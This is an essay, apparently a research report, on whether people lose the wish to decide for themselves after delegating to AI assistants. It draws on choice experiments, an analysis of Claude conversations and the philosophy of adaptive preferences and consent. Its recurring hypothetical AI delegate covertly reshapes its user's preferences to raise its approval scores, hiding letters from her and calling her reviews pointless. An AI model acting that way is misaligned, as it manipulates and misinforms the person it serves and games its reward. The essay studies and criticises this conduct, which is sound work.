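People paid about half as much to choose for themselves when the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person's decision. Freundt and colleagues suggest that part of what people pay for is not having another person decide for them. The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because they recruited the coin group more than a year after the others.

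The coin also suggests another explanation for the main result. When people like two options equally, some may dislike leaving the choice to chance, and others may enjoy it. To a participant, an unknown stranger's choice is a little like a random draw, so someone might pay to choose because they dislike randomness, without caring who decides. Freundt and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their experiments how much of the price comes from each motive. A dislike of randomness should apply at least as much to a coin as to a stranger, so it does not easily explain why people paid more to avoid the stranger than the coin, but it could explain some or all of what they paid to avoid the coin. Among the 97 people in the coin group with the most consistent answers, the average price was only 15 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

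An AI delegate compares the options as a person would, but handing it a decision, like leaving the decision to a coin, doesn't put another human being in charge. If people mainly dislike having another person decide for them, they may feel little reluctance to hand decisions to an AI, even on the first day. Freundt and colleagues point out that people could also object more to a machine than to a person.

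*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting, that measured how willing the same people were to delegate to an AI and to a human. People delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's reluctance to use algorithms may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for making their own decisions.

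If so, Ada would still want to decide for herself when her assistant is an AI, but less strongly than when it is a human. A company that replaced human assistants with AI might see its customers hand over more decisions, and wrongly conclude that they had stopped caring about control.

People's willingness to delegate also seems to depend on the kind of algorithm. The project summary *trust in interactions with ai systems* describes an experiment, carried out with Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, in which people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that used their earlier choices to try to choose what they would have chosen. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main reason for the difference.

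Ada's delegate is more like the less popular algorithm, since it tries to learn what she likes. People may be more protective of choices that express their own tastes, or they may doubt that an algorithm can learn those tastes. People in this experiment also tended to stick with their initial decision about whether to delegate, so there is no sign that using an algorithm for a short time makes people delegate more and more. But they may have stuck with it out of inertia, which kept many people on Bing in the search-engine experiment, so this doesn't show that their wish to decide was stable.

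### Recent practice and mental effort

Whether Ada's wish to decide for herself would fade may depend on why people like choosing. If they have learned to value it over a lifetime of getting better results that way, a few months without it should make little difference. If they enjoy choosing itself, they might want it less once they stop.

Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tried to separate these explanations. Students opened one of two boxes 50 times to win points. In another round of 50, they had to open whichever box the computer had marked. Unknown to them, they won the same number of points in both rounds. The researchers then asked whether they would rather choose for themselves or let the computer choose in a third round, which never took place. Of 163 students, 83% wanted to choose for themselves. They had enjoyed choosing more than following the computer,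 and the more they had enjoyed it, the more likely they were to want to choose again. How many points they thought they had won made no measurable difference.

This 83% is hard to compare with the 54% who paid to choose in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, because choosing cost the students nothing and they couldn't say that they didn't mind. In another version, 44 students decided before each box whether to choose it themselves. When the researchers later let them say that they didn't mind, 39% did, while 52% preferred to choose for themselves and 9% preferred the computer.

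To find out how much recent practice mattered, Shoval and colleagues asked other people to read the instructions and state a preference before opening any boxes. Among the 199 who believed they were about to play, 73% wanted to choose for themselves, so playing the game seems to have raised the share by about ten percentage points. Shoval and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing is rewarding in itself, beyond what people have learned from its results.

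This is some evidence that the wish fades with disuse. If choosing makes people want to choose more, someone who hands over their choices will lose that encouragement. But even people who hadn't just been choosing boxes mostly wanted to choose them, so the result suggests a modest decline at most. The comparison is also between separate experiments, some in the laboratory and some online, with different prizes.

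The ten-point difference may have another cause. The students who played had also spent 50 trials following the computer's instructions, and may have wanted to choose because they disliked being told what to do. In one of the experiments, students who followed the computer first rated their enjoyment of that round at 5.3 out of 9 on average, while those who had already played a round in which they chose for themselves rated it at 3.4. In the other experiment, the averages were much closer, at 5.2 and 4.9. If following instructions is unpleasant mainly just after one has been free to choose, Ada would have found her delegate most irritating in its first weeks, and less so two years later, when she had no recent freedom to compare it with.

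Mental effort also affects the wish. In another experiment, students had to remember how many points they had won on the previous trial while opening the boxes. They did not enjoy choosing noticeably more than following the computer, and only 66% wanted to choose in the next round. The researchers told some of them that the memory task would stop, but this group was no keener to choose, so the students weren't just trying to save effort in the next round. When the researchers told another group to pick boxes as randomly as possible, only 45% wanted to go on picking. The appeal of choosing seems to depend on being able to consult one's own preferences.

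Dykstra and colleagues (2026) likewise found that having to consider a choice made people more willing to give it up. This suggests that a delegate could weaken Ada's interest in deciding by consulting her too often. If it asks her to approve every bag of onions at the end of a working day, she may start to find deciding a chore. She might sincerely tell it to stop asking, but still want to plan a meal on holiday. An experimenter who questioned her only on weekday evenings could mistake tiredness for a lasting loss of interest in deciding.

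### What years of experience might do

Hour-long experiments can't show the effects of two years. One way to study longer experience is to compare people who grew up with different amounts of freedom to decide.

Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the wish to decide in large samples from nine countries. The wish was widespread overall, but its strength varied greatly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity. The differences between countries seemed related to power distance, a measure of how people view and accept hierarchy, but not to how individualistic a country was.

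Such large differences suggest that the wish isn't a fixed part of human nature, and that upbringing or institutions may shape it. But nine countries are too few to say much about causes. People who care less about deciding for themselves might tolerate more hierarchy, which would produce the same pattern even if living in a hierarchy had no effect on them.

The division of Germany is a better comparison, because people who had shared a country lived for four decades under very different governments. Schmelz, Ziegelmeyer and Bowles compared East and West Germans in experiments on control aversion, the tendency to respond badly when another person restricts one's choices. This aversion was weaker among people raised under the Communist state, and it recovered among later cohorts. The experiments are some of the best evidence that long experience of having others decide can change how people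 feel about it.

Even so, they are an imperfect guide to what a helpful delegate would do. Aversion to control is a reaction to limits imposed by someone else, whereas Ada invited her delegate and can dismiss it. She might resent a rule about what she may eat as much as ever and still have no interest in choosing her dinner. The East German state also punished disobedience, so people had reason to learn not to react, but Ada's delegate gives her no such reason. On the other hand, people who live under coercion often know what they are missing and may go on wanting it, while a pleasant service gives its users little to resist.

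The age at which the experience begins could also matter. The state influenced people from childhood, through schools, youth organisations and their parents' advice, but Ada was an adult with settled habits when she got her delegate. A child who grows up with a delegate might be a closer comparison. The recovery among later cohorts shows that a society can regain its aversion to control when new people grow up under different institutions, but it isn't evidence that anyone who had lost the aversion got it back.

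There is also reason to expect the wish to decide to grow stronger as a delegate takes over more decisions. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, whose method measures the value of one additional choice, suggest that people may value it less the more choices they already make, as with other goods. Somebody who decides things all day at work might happily let a delegate plan dinner. If Ada's delegate had taken over almost everything, she might value the few remaining decisions more, and insist on choosing the wine even if she were glad never to think about groceries.

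### People who hand decisions to Claude

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 shows what some people do when an AI is available to decide for them. One AI model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A second rated the rest for several kinds of risk, on a scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

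One of these risks, which Sharma and colleagues call action distortion potential, arises when users hand over actions or decisions that involve their values. Severe cases, in which the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three main risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

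In some conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, sent the AI's words unchanged and immediately came back for the next message. Some told the AI that they couldn't think for themselves. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. These people had handed over far more of their decisions than Ada has.

People can hand over decisions and still want to make them. Some of the most dependent users kept coming back compulsively even though they had said they meant to act independently. They evidently still wished to decide, but couldn't manage it or didn't trust themselves to. Users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted also still cared about speaking for themselves. They said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

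In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way. They consider this a lower bound, since many people who regret a message will never tell the AI. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting a fading wish to decide, because people who have stopped caring whether their words are their own would have nothing to regret and so would leave no such sign.

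Handing over decisions seems to have become more common among users who rate their conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. People discussed risky subjects more often, but the share also rose within those subjects.

Sharma and colleagues did not follow individuals from one conversation to the next, so the trend may reflect something other than users gradually losing the wish to decide. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its answers. As the models improved, users may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Newer versions of Claude may have behaved differently, or people may have grown more comfortable discussing private matters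 with it.

Users gave these conversations above-average approval. They may have lost interest in deciding, but they may also never have had much, or may simply have liked being told they were right. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. People seem to like handing over a decision more at the time than after they have seen the result.

Many people who use AI still seem to want some control. Some respondents in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, for example, wanted AI to do the work while they kept the final say. Someone could let an AI do more and more of the work for years without giving that say up. But keeping it can be a way to catch mistakes, and people might stop wanting it once mistakes became rare. To find out whether people value the final say for its own sake, researchers would have to ask about an AI that respondents believed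 would never make a mistake.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured the same people's wish to decide over months of delegating to an AI, so the evidence that this wish fades is indirect. It comes from hour-long experiments, comparisons between different people, and conversations that show what users do more clearly than what they want.

Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether the wish to decide for oneself fades. They would randomly assign some people a delegate for their meals or calendars and have the others keep deciding for themselves. At the start and again after several months, they would find pairs of options that each person liked equally and measure how much that person would pay to choose between them. Matching the options each time would keep changes in taste from distorting the result. If Ada had come to love dal, the researchers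 would find two dal dishes she liked equally and see whether she still paid to pick one.

Researchers would also need to measure the wish to decide for oneself in areas the delegate had never touched. If Ada stopped caring who chose her dinner but would still pay to choose her own holidays, she would have lost interest in only one chore. A decline in both would be much more worrying. Researchers could also take the delegate away for a month and measure again to see whether the wish comes back with practice.

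The study would have to be fairly large because people differ so much in how they feel about choosing. Judging by the spread of prices that Freundt and colleagues found, the study would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% fall in the average price, if the researchers compared the groups only at the end. Measuring each person twice could reduce that number.

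The researchers should also report the whole range of prices, because the average might not change if some people lost the wish to decide for themselves completely while others came to value their few remaining choices more.

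## When adapted preferences should be discounted

Suppose such a study found that Ada had really lost her wish to decide. She now prefers to leave her meals, purchases and evenings to the delegate, and the company that makes it can truthfully say that she is getting what she wants. How far this justifies the arrangement depends on how much weight a preference deserves when the arrangement itself helped produce it. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 1980s, mostly about much harsher arrangements.

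### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) saw a problem here for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him.

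Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has adjusted it to the available options without noticing. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has changed a belief, because he now wrongly thinks the grapes are sour. Elster is more interested in a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer wants them. In his example, someone who misses a promotion might say that their bosses fear their ability, which is a mistake about the situation, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what they value.

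People can also adjust their wants on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can make people happier without making them less autonomous. A man in a disappointing marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may work at appreciating his wife's good points. Elster thinks unnoticed adaptation usually takes the first form and character planning the second. Unnoticed adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people want less than they could have. Ada did not plan her character, which would have meant noticing that fussing over dinner made her miserable and setting out to care less about it.

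According to Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, the two also differ in that only character planning produces a coherent set of preferences. The fox turns against these grapes but presumably still likes ripe grapes in general. Similarly, Ada might say that she doesn't care who runs her life, yet be dismayed if her daughter said the same. That would be some evidence that her indifference doesn't fit with her other values.

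Some people want things because they can't have them. Elster calls such preferences counter-adaptive, and his example is someone who would rather live in London when in Paris, and in Paris when in London. If Ada demanded control whenever the delegate withheld it and lost interest whenever she got it back, her demands would be no better a guide to what she values than her contentment is now. Elster finds counter-adaptive preferences less troubling than adaptive ones because losing them makes people both freer and happier, while losing an adaptive preference may make someone freer but less happy.

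### Sending the labourer home

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. In his example, based on an argument by the economist Amartya Sen, a farm labourer could earn more in a factory but doesn't want to live in the city. If he moves anyway and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what life there is like, or he may just have got used to it. If he has learned, his new preference deserves more weight than the old one, because he now knows both ways of life.

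Elster's test for someone who moved from the countryside to the city and came to prefer it is to send him back. If he soon prefers the countryside again, he had only got used to the city. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. Elster admits that the test isn't conclusive, because an addiction can also persist after a move, and people can lose a preference they acquired by learning.

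For Ada, the equivalent is a few months without the delegate. If she still wanted it back afterward, she may have learned that she is better off with it, though she may also have lost the skill of managing without it. If she came to enjoy deciding again, her contentment with the delegate was probably habit. But her enjoyment of deciding would depend on her situation just as much as that contentment did, so it wouldn't show what she really wants. Elster points out that if people's preferences always follow their circumstances, we can't use them to decide which circumstances are better.

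One could instead compare how satisfied Ada is in each situation. Elster replies by imagining that people were content before the Industrial Revolution, and that afterwards their wants grew faster than their incomes. They would be less satisfied, but none of them would want to go back. Someone who added up satisfaction would have to call industrialisation a mistake. Elster thinks this can't be right in every such case, because a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. If he is right, a company could not justify Ada's arrangement just by showing that she rates her weeks at 9 with the delegate and 6 without it.

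But this argument counts against Ada's contentment only if that contentment is adaptive, and one of Elster's tests suggests it isn't. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped the want. The fox fails this test, but Ada passes it because she could take back any decision tomorrow. Elster adds that such a want may still come from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms". He condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants outright, so he would object if the delegate had set out to change Ada's.

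The weak point is Ada's knowledge of her options. After the delegate has spent two years finishing her orders and answering her invitations, she may no longer know what she is turning down. If the choir has been writing to ask her back and the delegate files the letters without telling her, she doesn't know she could rejoin. Her preferences may then adapt to the options she thinks she has, much as the fox's did.

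Elster also describes a risk for people who choose their own restrictions. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Later, they may want to stay together because leaving is hard, and would have changed their minds if it had been easy. Similarly, Ada hired the delegate because she wanted to make fewer decisions, but having it may be part of the reason she still wants that today.

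One more of Elster's tests could help to show whether this has happened. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and P₂ their preferences when another set is. He tentatively suggests that the preferences are autonomous only if there are no two options x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

When the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries. Suppose that before the delegate arrived, Ada preferred planning dinner herself to letting her sister plan it, and that she now prefers to let her sister do it. The delegate's arrival added an option but made her sister no better at planning dinner, so the reversal would suggest that Ada had lost interest in deciding, and had not just found a good assistant. The reversal might still have an innocent explanation, such as Ada having learned how much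 of her evening the planning took up.

### Contentment and deprivation

Sen was concerned with poverty. People who live with hardship for a long time often learn to be satisfied with very little, so a government that measured their wellbeing by their reported satisfaction would underestimate how badly off they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that many writers give this as a reason not to equate wellbeing with happiness. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefer to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

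In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues against treating all existing preferences as equally good guides to policy. One of her cases is a group of severely malnourished women she talked with in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, she reports, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and didn't consider them unhealthy. Malnutrition harms people whether or not they think it does, so the women's lack of complaint is no evidence that they had enough to eat.

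The case is a less clear example of adapted tastes. The women knew no other way to live, so the programme may have changed their beliefs about health without changing what they valued. This hardly matters for Sen and Nussbaum's purposes, since they want to know whether contentment reliably shows that people are well off, and in either case it doesn't.

Ada eats well and can take back her decisions. As long as that remains true, Sen and Nussbaum have little reason to object, because on their view people may choose not to use a capability they have. The ability to plan one's own life is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, so she would have grounds for concern if Ada could no longer plan a week without help. That objection would not apply if Ada lost only the wish to plan, because she would still have every capability on the list.

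The philosopher Serene Khader, whose work concerns women in poor countries, also starts from harm. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and if they might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require the preference to be irrational or the process that forms it to be unconscious. She also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy, because saying so places the fault in them rather than in their circumstances.

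In much of her book, Khader warns people who want to help that they may assume a woman likes her situation when she is making the best of it, or miss a trade-off that someone else has forced on her. A wife who has unprotected sex despite the danger of HIV may care a great deal about her health, but if she refuses, she could lose the income and physical safety that depend on her husband. In a review of the book, Ann Cudd asks why anyone should call preferences like this adaptive when the only problem is the set of options. Khader's hardest cases are people who don't prefer to flourish even after respectful discussion, and she admits that they are difficult for her theory.

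Ada's preference does not meet all of Khader's conditions. She formed it in comfort, with her options open. Letting someone else choose dinner also seems consistent with basic flourishing, which Khader deliberately leaves vague and minimal. Some of the Claude users who asked whether to shower or eat first may come closer to meeting the conditions, particularly those who said they couldn't think for themselves. Khader's account therefore gives us a reason to worry about how much control a person has handed over, but little reason to worry merely because they no longer mind.

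### The objection from disability

Outsiders who discount other people's contentment can be badly wrong. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair says her life is good and she doesn't long to walk. A non-disabled observer might dismiss this as sour grapes. She knows far more than the observer about living with her disability, but the observer can cite that same experience as the reason her judgment has adapted, and then nothing she says could count in her favour. Khader describes the similar mistake of seeing an unfamiliar way of living well as a deprived one.

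Similarly, a friend who loves cooking might find it sad that Ada no longer plans her meals. But Ada has lived both with and without a delegate, while her friend has only lived without one. If experience of both sides gives a preference more weight, as Elster thinks it usually does, Ada's opinion should count for more than her friend's unless there is a specific reason to distrust it, beyond the fact that her preferences changed with her circumstances. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues more generally that if something is wrong with adaptive preferences, it can't be that they are adaptive.

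Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's interests from those that are unreliable guides to what others owe them. The second kind can still be a good guide to the person's interests, so we can take people's contentment seriously without letting it decide what they are owed. The woman in the wheelchair may be right that her life is good, but the council still owes her a ramp.

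This distinction fits Ada's case. She may be right that she is better off leaving dinner to the delegate, but it doesn't follow that the company may remove the review button because she never uses it, or stop telling her what the delegate has turned down. A designer could fully respect her preference and still owe her a way to take back control.

### Influence that must stay hidden

Neither Elster's tests nor the capability approach explains what would be wrong if the delegate had quietly changed what Ada wants while leaving all her options open. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) comes closer. Colburn says that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. He thinks Elster was right that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy but never satisfactorily explained why. It can't be just because they form unnoticed, since hunger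 and sleepiness do too.

Colburn argues that adapted preferences should be discounted because the influence behind them is covert. An influence is covert if it can explain someone's preference only as long as that person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema inserts single-frame advertisements for ice cream into a film. People come out wanting ice cream and believe they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the advertisements, they may disown the craving, or they may decide they want ice cream anyway, for reasons of their own. Either way, the advertisements alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. The influence on the fox's preference is covert in the same way. He couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach.

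Colburn's test can be applied separately to each thing that might have changed Ada.

| Why Ada stopped wanting to choose | Could she know this and keep the preference for the same reason? |
|---|---|
| She learned that the delegate chooses better | Yes |
| She got used to not choosing | Probably, since people often say this about themselves |
| Tapping "approve" made the delegate's choices feel like her own | Probably not, because the feeling depends on a mistake |
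| The delegate kept telling her that reviewing was pointless, because her scores rose when she stopped | Only if the advice still seems sound once she knows why she got it |

On this account, ordinary habit doesn't threaten Ada's autonomy. Many of the people who kept Bing in the search-engine experiment knew they had simply got used to it, and evidently didn't mind. The last two rows, in which the delegate has shaped how Ada sees her own choices, are more worrying.

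Colburn's test is whether Ada could accept the true explanation of her preference and still hold it. A company couldn't pass it merely by publishing a notice, because people can know that a technique is in use without accepting that it explains what they now think. Warnings likewise didn't protect people from the biased writing assistant.

He does allow hidden methods in one situation. Someone who has tried and failed to change their own tastes might ask an expert in covert influence to do it for them. He counts this as character planning because the person knowingly chose to have the methods used. Ada could therefore tell her delegate to make her like vegetables by any hidden method, but she hasn't told it to make her stop caring who decides.

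Colburn (2015) proposes in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. This is hard to accept as a rule for every case. If a trick got Ada to try dal and she now enjoys it three times a week, those dinners seem good for her.

### Bruckner's defence

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences people acquire through hidden influence. What caused a preference is a separate question from what justifies keeping it. The filmgoer who learns about the advertisements and still wants an ice cream isn't making a mistake.

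Bruckner had already argued that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational. Someone who can't become a concert pianist and comes to love teaching the piano has adapted, and hardly anyone would tell them to go back to wanting the impossible. La Fontaine makes a similar point in his fable of the fox and the grapes, which Elster quotes at the head of the chapter *Sour grapes* in his 1983 book. After the fox dismisses the grapes as too green, La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

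For Bruckner, the adaptive preferences worth acting on are those the person endorses on reflection. Bruckner later added that people should reflect on how they formed the preference as well as on what they prefer. Ada would therefore have to consider whether she is happy to be someone who doesn't choose her own dinner, and whether she is happy with how she became that person. She might well say yes to the first. To judge the second, she would need to know, for instance, that the delegate had ordered plain meals because they were easier to get right, and that its score rose as she grew to like them. If she knew all this and didn't mind, Bruckner would have no objection to her arrangement.

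A difficulty for any view of this kind is that the endorsement may have the same origin as the preference. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she sides with her wish to obey and wants to be free of her reluctance. Yet many people would say the reluctance is more truly her own.

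Ada might have a much milder version of this conflict. She feels a moment of mild annoyance when the delegate declines an invitation without asking her, then tells herself that she used to be far too controlling. On reflection, she thinks the annoyance is a bad habit. But it could equally be what remains of her wish to decide, and we can't tell which from her approval of the delegate. Whether such approval can still authorise the delegate is a question for theories of consent.

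Bruckner's case is stronger if Ada is better off, but it isn't obvious from which point in her life to judge that. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. After an experience changes what a person cares about, what they now want may be better for them than the alternatives, even though a different path might have been better for them judged from before the change. It may be kinder to leave Ada's arrangement alone now, but her contentment would be no reason to start new customers on the same path.

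### Freedom and the missing wish

A person might also become less free without being worse off or having been deceived. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, concluded that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open, including doors they don't want to go through. He had at first described liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires, but later saw that this couldn't be right. In a passage that Elster quotes, he argues that it would let him make people free by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. By that definition, a prisoner who stopped wanting to leave his cell would be free.

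Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, discusses a similar problem about satisfaction, which is that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference. A delegate that scores well by making Ada easier to please does the second. Berlin's argument shows why the delegate's maker can't say this makes her freer. But if all the doors are still open, she also isn't less free on Berlin's view just because she stopped wanting to use them.

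In Berlin's example, someone else conditions the person, which is manipulation. Elster thinks Berlin overlooked the Stoic who deliberately learns to want only what he can have. Elster is willing to call such a person free. Ada differs from both the prisoner and the Stoic, because nobody locked her in and she didn't set out to change herself.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau replies to Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature. Slaves lose everything in their chains, Rousseau wrote, even the desire to escape from them, so Aristotle had mistaken an effect of slavery for its cause. A company could make the same mistake about Ada, although she isn't a slave and nobody forced her into her arrangement. If it surveyed customers after two years, found that few wanted to decide anything, and concluded that people don't care about control, it might be measuring the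 effect of its own product. It might also be right, since many people never cared much about choosing. To find out, the company would need to have surveyed the same customers before the two years began.

Berlin thought it absurd that a prisoner could free himself by adapting his desires. Philip Pettit's *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) argues that Berlin should have gone further, because it is just as absurd that someone could become free by ingratiation, that is, by charming a powerful person into not interfering. That person's options would stay open only while the powerful person remained in a good mood. Pettit concludes that people are free only if nobody has the power to close off their options at will.

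Pettit's view gives a reason to object to Ada's arrangement regardless of what she wants or how she came to want it. Suppose the company can change the delegate's terms whenever it likes, charge her for reviewing decisions, or keep the records she would need to manage without the delegate. Even if it never does any of these things, on Pettit's view she is unfree in those respects because she depends on the company's goodwill. A customer who has stopped wanting control is also unlikely to notice or complain if the terms get worse. If Ada had a secure right to leave at any time and take her records with her, Pettit's objection would no longer apply, even if she never wanted to choose her own dinner again.

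## What consent means after preferences have been reshaped

To justify the delegate running so much of Ada's life, the company could point out that she agreed to it two years ago (initial consent), that she could cancel tomorrow and hasn't (standing consent), and that she says she is glad she signed up (approval after the fact). A change in her preferences affects each of these differently.

### Agreeing, staying and being glad

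Consent usually counts as valid if the person knew what they were agreeing to, was capable of deciding, and acted voluntarily. If the arrangement continues, they must also be able to withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions for autonomy. Competency conditions concern whether people can reason and control themselves, and authenticity conditions concern whether the desires they act on are their own. A company can easily check that Ada is a competent adult who has read the terms. Checking whether her desires are her own is much harder, and they may not be if the delegate helped to form them.

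| Consent | What it normally needs | What a change in preferences affects |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Information, capacity and freedom from pressure | Information, if Ada didn't know that her preferences might change |
| Standing | The same, plus a real power to withdraw | The wish that would lead her to use that power |
| After the fact | Knowledge of what happened, and a judgement of her own | The standards by which she judges |

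When Ada agreed to let the delegate choose her meals, she did not agree to lose interest in choosing them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill accepts that the state may require sellers to label poisons, because a buyer can't want to be unaware that a product is poisonous. By the same reasoning, a company that knew its customers tended to stop caring about decisions should tell new customers. At present a company could honestly say only that this might happen, because nobody has measured it. People can validly consent to unknown risks, as patients do in drug trials, but only if they know they are taking them.

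Ada continues to consent by not cancelling. Mill thought that when someone voluntarily stays in a situation, we may presume that it is at least endurable to them. This makes sense if they would leave when it stopped being endurable. Ada still cares about food, so she would probably leave if the meals became awful, and her staying is decent evidence that they haven't. But her staying is poor evidence that losing the wish to decide was acceptable to her, because someone who has lost that wish has no reason to leave because of the loss.

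Approval after the fact comes too late to give permission. If a friend borrows Ada's car without asking, she may forgive him and even be glad he took it, but he still took it without her permission. Her approval today can authorise what the delegate does next. If she understands what it will order for dinner tonight and wants it to go ahead, that is normally enough to authorise the order. Whether her approval also excuses two years of influence on her preferences is a separate question.

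### Approval that the delegate produced

Later approval isn't enough to make it permissible to change someone. If it were, a delegate could make any change permissible by ensuring that the person came to approve of it. For example, it could justify making Ada indifferent to her friends, which would plainly be wrong, by also making her glad to be rid of them. If the delegate produced the approval, we need some other reason to think that producing it was permissible. This argument doesn't show that the delegate did anything wrong, only that Ada's approval can't settle the matter by itself.

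Her approval might still be evidence that the change was good for her, by whatever standard we use. By Bayes' rule,

odds after she approves = odds before × P(she approves | good change) / P(she approves | bad change)

If people approved of 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, Ada's approval would triple the odds that the change to her preferences was good. If the delegate had learned to win approval 90% of the time whether a change was good or bad, her approval would leave the odds unchanged. Most real cases probably lie in between, so approval the delegate has produced is weaker evidence but not worthless.

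Teachers, therapists and friends also change people who are later glad of it, and the argument doesn't condemn all such influence. A girl who hates her reading lessons may be grateful for them at thirty, and the lessons helped to form the tastes with which she judges them. But the case for teaching her to read doesn't depend on her gratitude. Reading gives her access to opinions her teacher doesn't share, including criticism of how she was taught, so she is better able to disapprove of the lessons than she would have been without them. Schooling can also lack this defence, and its pupils might still grow up just as grateful. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives party political propaganda in schools as an example of a government abusing its power to shape what citizens want.

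People can also approve of a result without approving of how it came about. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates their crotchety teacher's methods. Ada may likewise be glad that she no longer fusses over dinner, but object when she learns that the delegate told her every evening how rarely she changed anything, and that it did so because her scores rose when she stopped reviewing.

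In therapy, the client usually asks for the change before it happens. Someone who asks for help to stop panicking on trains wanted that before meeting the therapist, so the therapist didn't create the wish. If the therapist also made the client content to keep paying for sessions indefinitely, the client's original request wouldn't count as consent to that.

Friendship is the hardest of the three to distinguish from Ada's case, because friends rarely ask permission to influence each other. A friend may turn Ada into a jazz lover without either of them intending it. But she influences him too, her other friends pull her in other directions, and he doesn't usually gain anything if she stops questioning him. If he did gain, and discouraged her from seeing anyone else, we would give much less weight to her being glad to have met him.

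Ada's delegate may have changed her as innocently as the friend did. But it handles most of her daily decisions, and the company may profit if she stops questioning them. Mill held that if people are free to do something, others should be free to advise them to do it, but he was less sure about advisers who profit from the advice. He thought that because sellers of alcohol have an interest in encouraging excess, the state is justified in restricting the trade and requiring guarantees, though not in banning it. The same approach seems reasonable for a company that earns more when its customers stop wanting to decide.

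### Telling her how it happened

One way out of the circle is to ask Ada how she came to have her preference, as well as what she prefers. John Christman proposed such a test in 1991. As Mele (1993) describes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

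This test applies to Ada as she was during the change, when she still had some of her old preferences. But a gradual change can pass it. In the first month, she might willingly give up choosing weekday dinners. Six months later, having lost interest in those, she might willingly give up weekends too, and then her evenings out. Ada accepts each step when she reaches it, although she would originally have refused the whole sequence.

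Christman later revised the test so that a preference is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on it in light of how it formed. Suppose Ada spent an afternoon going through the delegate's records, including its evening remarks and the effect of each on her scores. If she then felt alienated from her own contentment, the preference would fail the test.

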